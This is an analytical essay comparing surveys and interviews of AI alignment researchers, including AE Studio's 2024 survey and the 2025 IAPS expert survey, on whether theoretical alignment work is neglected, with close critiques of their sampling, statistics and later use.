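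Alternatively, the gap may lie outside all the listed groups. For example, respondents who wanted more research on the human brain could be dissatisfied with coverage without having any interest in existing theoretical agendas. Such work is hard to classify, as AE Studio's own programme shows. The company announced the programme in December 2023, with ideas such as brain–computer interfaces and training AI systems with signals from people's brains. In its survey write-up, AE Studio says its neglected approaches would probably all fall under "theory work", but Shallow Review treats the same ideas as empirical and classifies the programme as engineering.

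The researchers whom AE Studio cites in support of its approaches rated theoretical work lowest, which counts against its argument only if those approaches are theoretical. They seem closer to empirical work. One of the programme's main projects, self-other overlap, trains a neural network to represent other agents in much the same way as it represents itself, which sounds much more like machine learning than agent foundations. AE Studio may have been using "theory" to mean anything that didn't fit elsewhere.

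Respondents may be right to find theory less promising. They know the field better than most people, and some have probably tried theoretical work and given up. They could still consistently believe that coverage is poor if the missing approaches are ones nobody has thought of. But people tend to choose research they already believe in, so in a field with many more interpretability researchers than theorists, interpretability will do well in a poll whether or not it is more promising. AE Studio similarly warns that the ranking reflects only the "idiosyncratic set of current alignment researchers" working within the Shallow Review's categories, and that it doesn't show that theorists should switch to interpretability.

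Comparing respondents' ratings of theory would help to separate these readings. If respondents who thought coverage was poor rated theory higher than other respondents did, some of them probably thought theory was what was missing. If they rated it the same or lower, they probably had something else in mind. AE Studio's write-up doesn't report this comparison, but it is easy to check with the anonymised data AE Studio released. Either result would show only what respondents believe about theory, and they could all be wrong.

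### What respondents wrote about neglect

The form also included an optional question: "What, if anything, do you think is neglected in the current alignment research landscape?" and a follow-up about why. Respondents could name anything, including work outside the Shallow Review's categories.

AE Studio had a language model summarise the answers instead of counting them, because there was a lot of text and the company had strong opinions of its own. The summary was more than half as long as the whole write-up, and the company published it with the respondents' anonymised text. Using a model may have reduced the influence of AE Studio's opinions, but the summary makes it hard to tell whether three people or thirty named theory. Sorting the answers into categories by hand, with a second person checking, would have given a number for each kind of work.

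AE Studio then picked out its four biggest takeaways, which it openly called opinionated. None of them mentions theory or agent foundations. The two that bear most directly on neglect are:

- The field has no good way to correct its own mistakes or measure whether research has any impact. AE Studio considers this a neglected "meta-approach" worth funding.
- Alignment needs people from other disciplines, especially cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. Some respondents also recommended research on brain-like AGI, meaning AI that works on similar principles to the human brain.

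AE Studio was "excited to see" brain-like AGI come up. That is understandable given its interest in neuroscience, but it also shows why a count would have been better than a selection.

Some evidence suggests that respondents wanted more conceptual work. When a commenter from MATS asked which disciplines respondents had named, AE Studio listed philosophy and game theory among others, and said that several respondents had specifically mentioned epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Much of what philosophers could contribute to alignment would be conceptual research. In a separate Likert item, over 55% agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. But respondents could want more philosophers in the field without thinking that a particular conceptual agenda is neglected, and "several" could mean four people out of 125.

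One respondent took 30 minutes to complete the form and estimated that it would have taken 15 without the optional questions, which included the one about neglected approaches. AE Studio had left the optional questions out of its time estimate because it assumed busy people would skip them. If they did, the survey is missing most busy people's opinions about neglect.

### Patience and support for theory

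AE Studio reports that respondents who discounted the future more steeply tended to find theory more promising. The survey measured discounting by asking whether they would prefer a smaller sum of money now or a larger sum later. The standard scoring method assumes that people value an amount A after a delay of D days at A / (1 + kD). Someone who is indifferent between $50 today and $100 in 100 days has k = 0.01, and a higher k means steeper discounting.

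The correlation between k and support for theory was r = 0.19 (p = 0.03). AE Studio calls this moderate, but most researchers would call it weak. Differences in patience account for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory (r² ≈ 0.036). With 125 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.35, so the true correlation could be close to zero.

The correlation between patience and support for theory could also easily be a fluke. The p-value means that if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear in about 3% of samples. But AE Studio measured at least 13 traits and had ratings for at least four groups of research directions, which makes at least 52 possible correlations. Even if none were real, one would expect two or three out of 52 to have a p-value below 0.05. AE Studio doesn't mention correcting for this in its write-up.

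AE Studio suggests that people who discount the future may feel less urgency about alignment and so have more time for impractical work. The opposite prediction would have been just as reasonable, because theory usually takes longest to produce results, which should put off impatient people. Money may also matter more than urgency, since a poorly paid researcher has good reason to take $50 today. And alignment researchers as a group discounted the future very little, so the comparison is between patient people and slightly less patient ones. For these reasons, the result should not be used to explain who becomes a theorist.

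### Who answered?

One commenter started the survey but gave up because they found it long and badly worded. They argued that experienced researchers would have done the same, especially since the survey came from a for-profit company new to the field, and that the respondents would therefore be mostly junior people with time to spare.

AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their alignment work and about 75% had been doing it for over a year. It pointed to a list of organisations with at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It also argued that taking part was a good use of time even for a well-paid researcher who cares about charity, because a $40 donation for 15 minutes comes to $160 an hour.

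The list of employers is evidence against the suggestion that respondents were hobbyists, but not against the suggestion that they were junior. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. About 18% said that they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, but some of these organisations may have been very small. The list has 24 different names (AI Safety Camp appears twice), and an organisation such as OpenAI could be included because of a single respondent. MIRI and ARC, two of the best-known institutions for theoretical work, are missing, although a group called Formalizing Boundaries is listed. Naming an employer was optional, so people from MIRI or ARC may still have taken part.

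The donations offer another clue. AE Studio lists them by recipient:

| Recipient | Respondents who chose it | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 37 | $1,480 |
| MATS | 26 | $1,040 |
| FAR AI | 11 | $440 |
| Center for AI Safety | 8 | $320 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 6 | $240 |
| Catalyze Impact | 5 | $200 |
| **Total** | **93** | **$3,720** |

At least 93 of the roughly 125 respondents were eligible. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the company stopped donating for responses after 9 March. Of the 93, 63 (about two-thirds) chose AI Safety Camp or MATS, both of which train people to do alignment research.

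One respondent offered an explanation for AI Safety Camp's lead. The survey had circulated in the camp's Slack workspace while the camp's funding was in doubt, and this person filled it in largely to send the camp $40, despite being unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that the camp's public appeal for money could have attracted donations from anyone, and that only 7 of the 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp. Both explanations could be true. The number involved could be higher than seven, since respondents could leave out their affiliation, but it would be surprising if all 37 donors were camp participants.

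The two sides also disagreed about whether this affects the results. The respondent found that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't, so experience mattered for at least one question. AE Studio says that its key results hold up under different ways of filtering the sample. The ranking of research directions is probably one of the more reliable results, because MATS saw the same order among its applicants. But MATS applicants are also mostly newcomers, so the agreement is weak evidence of what senior researchers think.

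When a reader asked who counts as an alignment researcher, AE Studio encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part and said that the form would record the differences. After publication, another reader asked how many alignment researchers there are and what share of them had responded, but nobody seems to have answered. If the older estimate of about 300 is roughly right, the 93 eligible respondents would be nearly a third of the field, a very high response rate for a form posted on a forum. Alternatively, AE Studio may have counted people whom the estimate left out.

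### AE Studio's interest and later use of the survey

AE Studio wanted to pursue neglected approaches before it ran the survey, and says so in the write-up. It also describes the project as exploratory, asks others to replicate the results, and released its data and code. These are good reasons not to suspect it of hiding anything, but the company's later writing has sometimes omitted the caveats.

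AE Studio published a version of the write-up on its website that leaves out the results for effective altruists. This version makes the ranking of research directions one of seven key results and includes the guess about prestige with it. The editing was a little careless. The forum version reports that effective altruists overestimated how much their community values intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, but the website version gives that figure for alignment researchers.

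*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, from May 2024, opens with the finding that most of the sampled researchers think the field is not on track. It argues that startups would lead more people to try neglected approaches. The post also invites readers to apply for consulting work at AE Studio and offers investors access to startups, so the company had a commercial interest in the conclusion. The survey provides no evidence about whether startups would help.

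In September 2024, *The case for a negative alignment tax* used the survey to argue for techniques that make AI systems both safer and more capable. It cites the 65% of respondents who rejected the idea that capabilities and alignment are mutually exclusive, and the roughly 70% who disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. These figures fit the argument well, although two respondents complained that the questions were unclear. The post describes the sample as "over one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers". The donations account for 93, and the 80% of respondents with "funding of some form" would be about 100 people, presumably including company employees.

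Two months later, *Making a conservative case for alignment* called outreach to conservatives another neglected direction, because more than 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers surveyed did not identify as conservative. That figure is correct for the two groups combined, in which 6 of about 375 people identified as conservative. Among the alignment researchers alone, 4 of about 125 did, so about 97% did not.

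The result about being on track has changed the most. Longterm Wiki's *AE Studio*, a reference page with a copy of the company's website from March 2026, has a version that calls the respondents "top alignment researchers", although the form was open to anyone associated with alignment. At the time of the survey, AE Studio said that it funded its research with consulting income, which kept it independent. Its current website describes the team as grant-funded and welcomes new funders, so a belief that the field overlooks good ideas may now help it raise money.

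AE Studio has dropped the word "top" from its website, but it still writes, in the present tense, that less than a tenth of alignment researchers expect current methods to be enough by the time AGI arrives. The original survey item was about whether alignment research was on track, and a respondent could agree that it was because they expected it to produce better methods. The respondents also answered in early 2024, so they can't have been thinking of the methods of late 2026.

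## What did the 2025 IAPS survey find about theory?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had specialists rate theoretical areas one at a time, whereas AE Studio's respondents had to give all theoretical work a single rating. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) found that its 53 respondents generally preferred evaluations and monitoring to theory. Most areas of alignment theory ranked in the lower half, but the three lowest-ranked areas concerned why neural networks learn so well, which isn't alignment theory. Respondents were deeply split over AI designs that allow proofs of safety.

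### Who rated what

O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 technical research areas in 20 categories, starting from a 2024 review of open problems in language model safety and consulting about 15 experts. They left out governance. They found example papers for each area and invited the first authors, along with some co-authors and other specialists. They invited 470 researchers on 21 December 2024 and another 45 in February to cover categories with few answers, then closed the survey on 4 March 2025. Of the 515 people invited, 53 (about 10%) rated at least one area.

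Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, spending about ten minutes on each category. They made 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either of the main questions, including everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. That left 76 areas in the ranking.

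This procedure avoids one problem with AE Studio's survey, which let people rate theory even if they had no experience of it. Everyone who rated decision theory for IAPS had picked "Theoretical foundations and provable safety in AI systems" as a category they knew about. But that category ranges from checking software to asking what an agent is. Each of its six areas got ratings from 10 to 12 people, so most raters probably rated all six, including some areas they knew only slightly.

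The procedure also meant that different people rated different areas. Three respondents rated the importance of forecasting new AI capabilities, and all three gave it the maximum score, which helped it rank first. The survey doesn't show how those three would have rated decision theory.

Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main field and 7% named public policy. That leaves about four people for all other fields, including philosophy.

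### Importance, tractability and promise

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They could also answer "I don't know" or skip the area.

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
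- **Tractability:** an additional investment of about $10 million over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements".

O'Brien and colleagues averaged each area's ratings for importance and for tractability, then multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. Decision theory, for example, averaged 3.70 for importance and 3.20 for tractability, so its promise score is 3.70 × 3.20 = 11.84. The highest possible score is 25. An area that everyone rated neutral on both questions would score 9, and most of the theoretical areas scored somewhat higher than that.

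The table shows the top five areas, followed by eliciting latent knowledge (which O'Brien and colleagues put under interpretability) and the six areas in the theory category. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Rank | Area | What researchers try to do | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling | Forecast which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
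| 2 | Weapons evaluations | Test models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception and scheming | Test how well models can deceive, strategise and persuade | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight of AI agents | Build tools that track what agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | Test models' skill at attacking and defending computers | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
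| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | Find out what a model knows but doesn't report | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust architectures | Design AI systems so that people can prove they are safe | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | Work out formally what it means to choose rationally | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | Prove that a given model or algorithm meets a specification | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
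| 59 | Embedded agency | Understand agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 71 | Causal incentives | Use causal models to predict and shape what an agent has reason to do | 2.90 (10) | 2.90 (10) | 8.41 |
| 72 | Control theory | Apply the mathematics of feedback to keep AI systems stable | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |

The theoretical areas received more ratings than most of the areas that scored above them. Only 14 of the 76 areas had ten or more importance ratings, including all six in the theory category. The exact order near the top could easily be due to chance, but it's less likely that a couple of hostile respondents caused theory's modest scores.

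Eliciting latent knowledge is the exception on importance. It scored 4.25, the same as estimating the cyber threats from advanced AI. But respondents rated the cyber threat work a point higher for tractability, which alone explains why it ranked 9th and eliciting latent knowledge ranked 39th. The survey's description of eliciting latent knowledge mentioned only methods for revealing hidden knowledge inside models, so some respondents may have been thinking of experiments on existing models instead of the original theoretical problem.

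It is also unclear how many decision theorists took part. O'Brien and colleagues list only one example paper for decision theory, and they list the same paper under ethical decision-making frameworks, so inviting its authors may have reached people with other interests. The researchers also sought out specialists in niche areas, which may have made up for this.

### The split over provable safety

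Respondents disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area for which O'Brien and colleagues report variances. The variance, which measures how far ratings spread around their average, was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. Detecting hidden capabilities, the area with the strongest consensus, had variances of 0.38 and 0.20.

O'Brien and colleagues don't publish individual ratings, but with only 12 respondents, readers can nearly work them out from the averages and variances. An average of 3.92 means the 12 importance ratings add up to 47. Assuming the reported variance of 2.63 is the sample variance, only two sets of ratings fit. The tractability ratings add up to 40, and only one set fits.

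| | Gave 5 | Gave 4 | Gave 3 | Gave 2 | Gave 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, first possibility | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Importance, second possibility | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tractability | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Of the 12 respondents who rated this area, at least seven strongly agreed that success would significantly reduce severe harm, three or four disagreed, and none were neutral. Half thought $10 million would bring measurable progress within two years, while a third thought it wouldn't. Most of the 12 thought the area was very important, and it ranked 45th because a minority's low ratings pulled down its average, not because respondents were generally indifferent.

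A funder who looked only at the promise score would miss these supporters. The minority could be right. People who have tried to prove things about large neural networks have good reasons to be pessimistic.

Respondents also disagreed strongly about areas outside theory. Feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability that tries to identify the concepts and mechanisms inside a network, ranked second for disagreement. Four of the ten most disputed areas concern hardware and infrastructure security. Causal incentives ranked eighth, but decision theory, formal verification and embedded agency were not in the top ten, so their middling scores probably reflect more lukewarm opinions.

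### Did respondents prefer practice to theory?

O'Brien and colleagues report a clear divide, with practical evaluation at the top and theory at the bottom. As examples of low-ranked theory they give the areas in the last three places:

- Double descent (74th) is a pattern in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise, and then fall again as the model gets larger.
- Implicit bias (75th) is the tendency of a training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.
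- Loss landscape analysis (76th) studies how a model's error changes as its internal settings change.

These three areas belong to the general theory of deep learning. Researchers in them study why neural networks learn and generalise, and their results might indirectly help with safety. But they don't ask what a goal is or when a powerful system would accept being shut down. Only three people rated each area. It would be a mistake to read the low scores as a judgement on agent foundations, especially as embedded agency ranked 15 places above the highest of the three. Defenders of alignment theory have a weaker case for discounting the low scores of causal incentives and control theory, which ranked just above these areas and received 10 or 11 ratings each.

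Some theoretical work did much better. Theoretical foundations for evaluation came 24th, with a promise score of 15.50 and 15 or 16 ratings on each question. Researchers in this area try to use general principles to predict what a model will be able to do, instead of relying on test scores alone. The area ranked well above many practical ones, including defending against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) at 51st, feature and circuit analysis at 60th, and training models with feedback from other AI systems at 69th.

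Several areas with a large conceptual component also did well, though with only four or five ratings each. Managing conflicts between different values came 10th. Finding a philosophical justification for the values that developers give to AI systems came 37th, above every area in the theory category. Transparency and communication between AI agents came 16th. This area includes how agents' similarity, and their reasoning about one another, affects whether they cooperate. Decision theorists study this kind of question, yet decision theory came 53rd, though different people rated it.

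The ranking therefore fits a preference for measuring AI systems better than a preference for practical work over theory. Respondents liked work that measures what models can do or are doing, including the theory behind such measurements. They were less keen on explaining how models learn, proving that models are safe, and several practical methods for making them behave as intended.

### Ten million dollars in two years

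The tractability question favours work that a funder can pay for and measure quickly. A team with $10 million could hire chemists and programmers, build a new test of weapons knowledge, and publish scores for a dozen models within the two years. A group of theorists might spend the same two years finding out that a popular definition of an agent fails when the agent can modify itself. That could save other people a decade of wasted effort, but a respondent could reasonably doubt that it counts as a "measurable" advance.

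O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their wording puts slow research at a disadvantage. They chose it because funders, researchers and policymakers have to make near-term decisions, often with sums of roughly this size. They wanted to show what a modest extra contribution would achieve, in contrast to "grand-challenge"-style bets. The wording makes sense for a foundation planning its next round of grants, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the field as a whole has too few theorists.

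The deadline probably handicaps theory more than the amount of money does. Ten million dollars is about four times the two-year funding that the second Shallow Review found for its theory agendas, though its figures were incomplete. If a theorist costs $200,000 a year, the money would pay for 25 people for two years, possibly more than worked full-time on those agendas in 2024. Some respondents may have doubted that anyone could find 25 more good theorists so quickly. That would lower the tractability rating even if they thought the problems were solvable, and the ratings don't separate doubts about hiring from doubts about the problems themselves.

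However, the importance ratings are harder to attribute to a budget or deadline, because that question had neither. Respondents only had to imagine that researchers had solved the problems and somebody had used the solutions. Embedded agency still averaged only 3.55, while each of the top five areas averaged at least 4.50. A longer deadline would probably have raised theory's scores, but not to the level of evaluations.

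Theorists could also object to the importance question. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths or $10 billion to make it concrete and understandable to experts from different backgrounds. But much of agent foundations is about keeping control of AI systems far more capable than people, where failure could kill everyone. The threshold puts that outcome in the same category as an accident that kills just over 100 people. A respondent who thought the smaller disaster much more likely could rate weapons evaluations above embedded agency without thinking less of the theory. The phrase about putting solutions into practice also fits theory poorly, since a better understanding of agents would reduce harm only if somebody used it to design something else.

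To make up for the short deadline, O'Brien and colleagues list, as possible long-term investments, nine areas that respondents considered important but less tractable. All nine averaged at least 4.0 for importance. Most concern the security of models and data centres, such as controlling who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Eliciting latent knowledge is eighth, and iterated distillation and amplification is ninth. The latter is a proposal for training stronger AI systems with the help of weaker ones by breaking hard tasks into easier parts. No theory areas are on the list, because none averaged at least 4.0 for importance.

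### What "undercapitalized" rests on

O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how neglected each area was, or how much money or staff it already had. Nevertheless, they call evaluations of dangerous capabilities "undercapitalized relative to its importance". They give three grounds:

1. Respondents rated these areas highly.
2. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised such work, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent.
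3. Outside the leading AI companies, only a small number of organisations do this work.

The comments are weak evidence. Five out of 31 is a small share, and people in most fields would like more money for their colleagues. The third ground, staffing, has no benchmark, and many other areas would qualify. By the second Shallow Review's estimates, evaluations already had more people than theory when the IAPS survey opened, so "undercapitalized" can't simply mean "thinly staffed" here.

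The ratings are better evidence because the tractability question was about additional money. A respondent who thought an area already had all the researchers it could use should have given it a low rating. The question therefore covers both tractability and neglectedness in the formula for an extra dollar's value. A high promise score is some reason to think another $10 million would be well spent, and theory's middling scores are some reason to doubt that it would be well spent on theory. But the scores show how strongly respondents agreed on average, not how much good the money would do. Two areas could both average 4.25 even if the same money would achieve ten times as much in one of them, as long as respondents considered both amounts significant.

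O'Brien and colleagues also say that a research area may lack support because money is short, funders don't know about the gap, there are too few trained people, or researchers can't get access to the most advanced models. Model access matters little to someone proving theorems about idealised agents. Theorists mostly need salaries and colleagues, so funding and training are more plausible obstacles for them, but the survey has no separate figures on this.

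### Sixteen missing directions

At the end of each category, respondents could name important areas that the list had missed. They proposed 16 different research directions. O'Brien and colleagues concluded from this that their list did not fully cover the technical work in progress. They don't name the directions, so readers can't tell how many were theoretical.

O'Brien and colleagues describe the 16 suggestions as showing a gap in their own list of research areas. People may already be working on all 16, so the suggestions don't necessarily support AE Studio's finding that existing agendas cover the plausible approaches poorly. Corrigibility has no area of its own among the 105 listed, although the third Shallow Review lists 19 outputs on it. Respondents who considered it the most neglected problem in alignment would have had to write it in or reflect it in their rating of another area.

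O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional, one piece of evidence among many. They had hoped for more than the 53 respondents they got, and may offer payment next time. They also note that the answers were unevenly spread and that machine learning academics may have favoured topics popular in their field. Some issues, they add, arose too late for the survey, such as those raised by models trained to reason at length before answering.

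Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research. If they did, theory's results are worse than they look, because the people who rated it had chosen theory as one of their areas of expertise, and the bias should have raised its scores. This might not hold if most of them worked on formal verification and had little interest in agent foundations, but then it is surprising that formal verification came only 54th.

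The survey's name may also have affected who answered. Respondents saw it introduced as a survey on "AI Assurance and Reliability", while the published report is about "Reliability & Security", and a version for the machine learning conference ICML, also called *Expert Survey*, is about "Safety & Security". Someone who studies the nature of agency might not think of their work as assurance research and so ignore the invitation. But the name can't have put off everyone, because the theory category attracted at least a dozen people, more than most of the others.

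### Use of the results and a similar exercise in 2026

IAPS soon cited the survey as evidence of its expertise in advice to the White House science office. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* proposed four goals for the 2025 national plan for AI research: better security and capability assessments of models, secure supply chains, ways to monitor adversaries' AI capabilities, and safe systems of many interacting agents. None of the four is theoretical. Three correspond to areas that respondents considered important, but monitoring adversaries has no counterpart among the survey's 105 areas, so the advice reflects IAPS's own priorities as well as the respondents'.

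O'Brien and colleagues said they would look into keeping the survey permanently up to date. As of early December 2026, no repeat of the survey or detailed reply to its results on theory is known.

The nearest thing to a successor comes from other organisations and covers a narrower subject. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a project of the research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular, had 14 experts rate the importance of possible security projects. Seven others estimated how much effort each would take. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, the team also searched for existing efforts and included them in the score:

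cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A project with an importance of 30 and an effort of 5 scores 30 / (5 × 1) = 6 if nobody is working on it, and 30 / (5 × 3) = 2 if two groups already are. The ranking therefore accounts for neglectedness, but crudely, because a group of three people counts as much as a group of fifty. The team also didn't count conceptual work without an implementation as an existing effort. If they applied the same rule to alignment research, a conceptual area could look neglected however many people were working on it.

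Formal verification did better in this exercise than in the IAPS survey. Gekker and colleagues report that it ranked ninth for importance, though it was not among the ten most cost-effective areas. The two results are compatible because the experts rated different things. The IAPS question was about proving that AI models and algorithms meet a specification. The 2026 project is mainly about the computers and networks around a model, for example proving that an AI agent can't send more than a certain amount of data out of a data centre. Such a limit is fairly easy to state precisely, but nobody has precisely defined what it means for a model to have good intentions.

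Gekker and colleagues also argue that AI coding agents could make formal verification much less laborious. In the past, few engineers knew how to use the tools, and producing verified software took an enormous amount of work. The IAPS respondents rated the tractability of formal verification at 3.09 in the winter of 2024–25, when coding agents were much weaker than they are now. They might well rate it higher today, but easier proofs would help less with embedded agency, where researchers are still looking for the right definitions.

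## What do interviews, broader polls and consensus reports add?

The AE Studio and IAPS ratings put most theoretical work below evaluations, but they don't show why. The 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* offer some reasons. The most common complaint was that the field relied too heavily on theoretical arguments. Nine interviewees said this about the arguments for why AI is dangerous, and four said something similar about research. Broader polls and consensus reports are less useful here because most concern risks or safety research as a whole.

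### The interview questions and the counts

Euan McLean, a communications specialist at the research organisation FAR.AI, did the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential), and how the AI safety community might prevent one. He also asked which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most, and what big mistakes the community had made. None of these questions was about which research approaches are neglected, and McLean deliberately avoided the details of technical concepts and philosophical arguments.

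McLean sorted the answers into themes and counted how many people raised each one. He describes no formal coding scheme, and for one chart he inferred some of the answers "from the vibe of the conversation". Many participants commented on early drafts, which should have caught the worst misreadings. The counts are minimums, and the charts in *What should AI safety be trying to achieve?*, one of the forum posts with the results, omit some of the less popular themes. If four people criticised theoretical research, the other 13 may have agreed, disagreed or never discussed it, so the counts can't show how many would have defended it.

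### What the interviewees wanted more of

When McLean asked for the most useful research direction, six people named mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, and two spoke against it. Four were excited about black-box evaluations, which test a model only through its behaviour, and four wanted more work on governance. Theoretical work appears only among the "honorable mentions", which include shard theory and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. This is similar to AE Studio's ranking.

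But some of the support for empirical work may also be support for clearer concepts. McLean lists "deconfusion of threat models" as one use of interpretability, for example by searching inside networks for long-term planning to find out whether the usual stories about AI takeover are possible. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as long-term planning. McLean also lists eliciting latent knowledge as a recommendation under black-box evaluations, although it began as a theoretical problem.

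Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt came closest to saying that an approach was neglected. Both thought black-box evaluations should get more work, relative to mechanistic interpretability, than they were getting. Cotra argued that evaluations could provide perhaps 85% of what the field needs, while interpretability might provide all of it, but only after breakthroughs that there might not be time for. Both approaches are empirical, but the argument about time would presumably count even more against theory.

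Four people believed that anything that improves society's understanding of the problem helps. Richard Ngo called this "almost axiomatic" and wanted researchers to study the values of AI systems in a fundamental way. Ngo didn't use "fundamental" to mean "abstract", since Ngo's example of good fundamental research was Epoch AI, an organisation best known for collecting data on trends in AI. Ngo also thought that some of Open Philanthropy's reports were too high-level to be robust.

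Ngo also had trouble with McLean's request that each person give a theory of change, meaning the steps by which their preferred research direction would reduce the risk. Ngo could make up such stories but mostly tried not to, because understanding helps in ways that nobody can predict. The story for an evaluation is simple, since the test reveals a danger and the company delays the release. The story for research into what a goal is would be much longer and more doubtful. Asking for a theory of change therefore puts conceptual work at a disadvantage, even if the interviewer has nothing against it. By the end of the project, McLean had become more sympathetic to research that simply improves understanding.

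### What "too theoretical" meant

The nine people who complained about theoretical arguments were mainly thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which were early and influential in making the case for AI risk. They wanted researchers to test the assumptions behind such arguments, which doesn't imply that they wanted less conceptual research.

One of the most detailed complaints is itself a piece of conceptual work. Alex Turner objected to Bostrom's argument that reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good behaviour) would produce an AI that tries to maximise its reward. Some systems trained this way might do so, Turner replied, but it isn't an inherent property of reinforcement learning. Conceptual researchers separate claims about what a method is from claims about what it tends to produce, and this takes no experiment. Turner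 can consistently think that the field has trusted too many abstract arguments and that somebody should check the concepts in them.

Adam Gleave was similarly torn. Gleave didn't find the "long, abstract style of investigation" very compelling, but warned that the field could also move too far away from it. Gleave thought AI safety was valuable because its researchers use reasoning to find problems that others miss when "the empirical evidence isn't staring them in the face".

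Another complaint, from Gillian Hadfield, suggests that the field may be missing some conceptual work. Hadfield argued that many AI safety researchers misunderstand norms and values because they don't consult the social sciences. In Hadfield's view, these researchers assume that everyone could agree on a list of "human values", whereas social scientists think norms arise from how people behave towards one another and can change. Hadfield's example was an old sign telling people to wear a mask. Most people know that the rule has lapsed, except perhaps in a hospital, but an AI system that had only learned to obey instructions might not. This view of norms led to empirical work, as Hadfield was running experiments to find out whether groups of AI agents can learn this kind of judgement.

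The four people who criticised theoretical research were mostly criticising past work. Two people faulted MIRI for relying on idealised models of agency such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly rational agent that no real computer could run. Adrià Garriga-Alonso was also pessimistic about current work, including John Wentworth's research, parts of singular learning theory, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that belongs to the learning-theoretic agenda. Garriga-Alonso's reason was that earlier purely theoretical projects hadn't worked very well.

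Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's past work but was no more hopeful about theory's future. He argued that theory was the best option when MIRI did much of this research, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. By the time of the interview, he thought that "the best work to do is all empirical". If he is right, people have left theory for a good reason.

However, Hubinger argues that experiments have become much easier. That makes theory less attractive by comparison, but no less useful than it was. How far the balance should shift toward experiments depends on whether experiments on existing models can answer the theorists' questions, some of which concern far more capable systems.

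Two interviewees thought researchers should focus on the possibility that human-level AI will come from the current kind of language model, however likely that is, because nobody can study a system from an unknown future paradigm. McLean compares this to watching out for a truck heading straight for you, even though heart disease is statistically the greater danger. But the comparison only works if you can't do anything about heart disease. People in agent foundations think they can do something about unknown systems, since a theorem about all agents would also apply to kinds nobody has built yet.

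MIRI's side of this argument is mostly missing. McLean approached several people there, but none was available, and he considers this an especially serious gap because so many interviewees criticised the institute. In the comments on his introductory post, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, one reader objected that the 17 interviewees included too many people close to AI companies and Open Philanthropy, and too many technical researchers, who tend to prefer empirical work to conceptual work. Another suspected that the list of the field's mistakes came from two camps complaining about each other, one wanting the field to be less theoretical and less insular, and the other wanting more independence from AI companies and more attention to policy. If this is right, the second camp was not defending theory.

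### Forty-eight experts with an unlimited budget

*The 2025 Peregrine Report* (MxSchons, 2025) is based on interviews with 48 experts at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government AI safety institutes. The interviewers asked them to imagine that they had unlimited money and could hire anyone, and to name projects that would have enough impact within two years to make them feel that humanity was "on track". They proposed 208 projects in eight domains, ranging from technical alignment research to international coordination and crisis preparation. Senior participants at a retreat then tested and prioritised proposals, and the team shared the results with funders, including Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation.

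The summary by MxSchons doesn't single out any conceptual or theoretical proposal, though some of the technical alignment proposals may be theoretical. Its only remark on the subject is that AI safety "isn't a field waiting for theoretical breakthroughs", because there are so many other things to try. Theoretical breakthroughs could still help, even though the field already has 208 projects to work on.

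The unlimited budget removes the doubts about hiring theorists that may have affected the IAPS ratings, but the two-year limit still puts slow research at a disadvantage.

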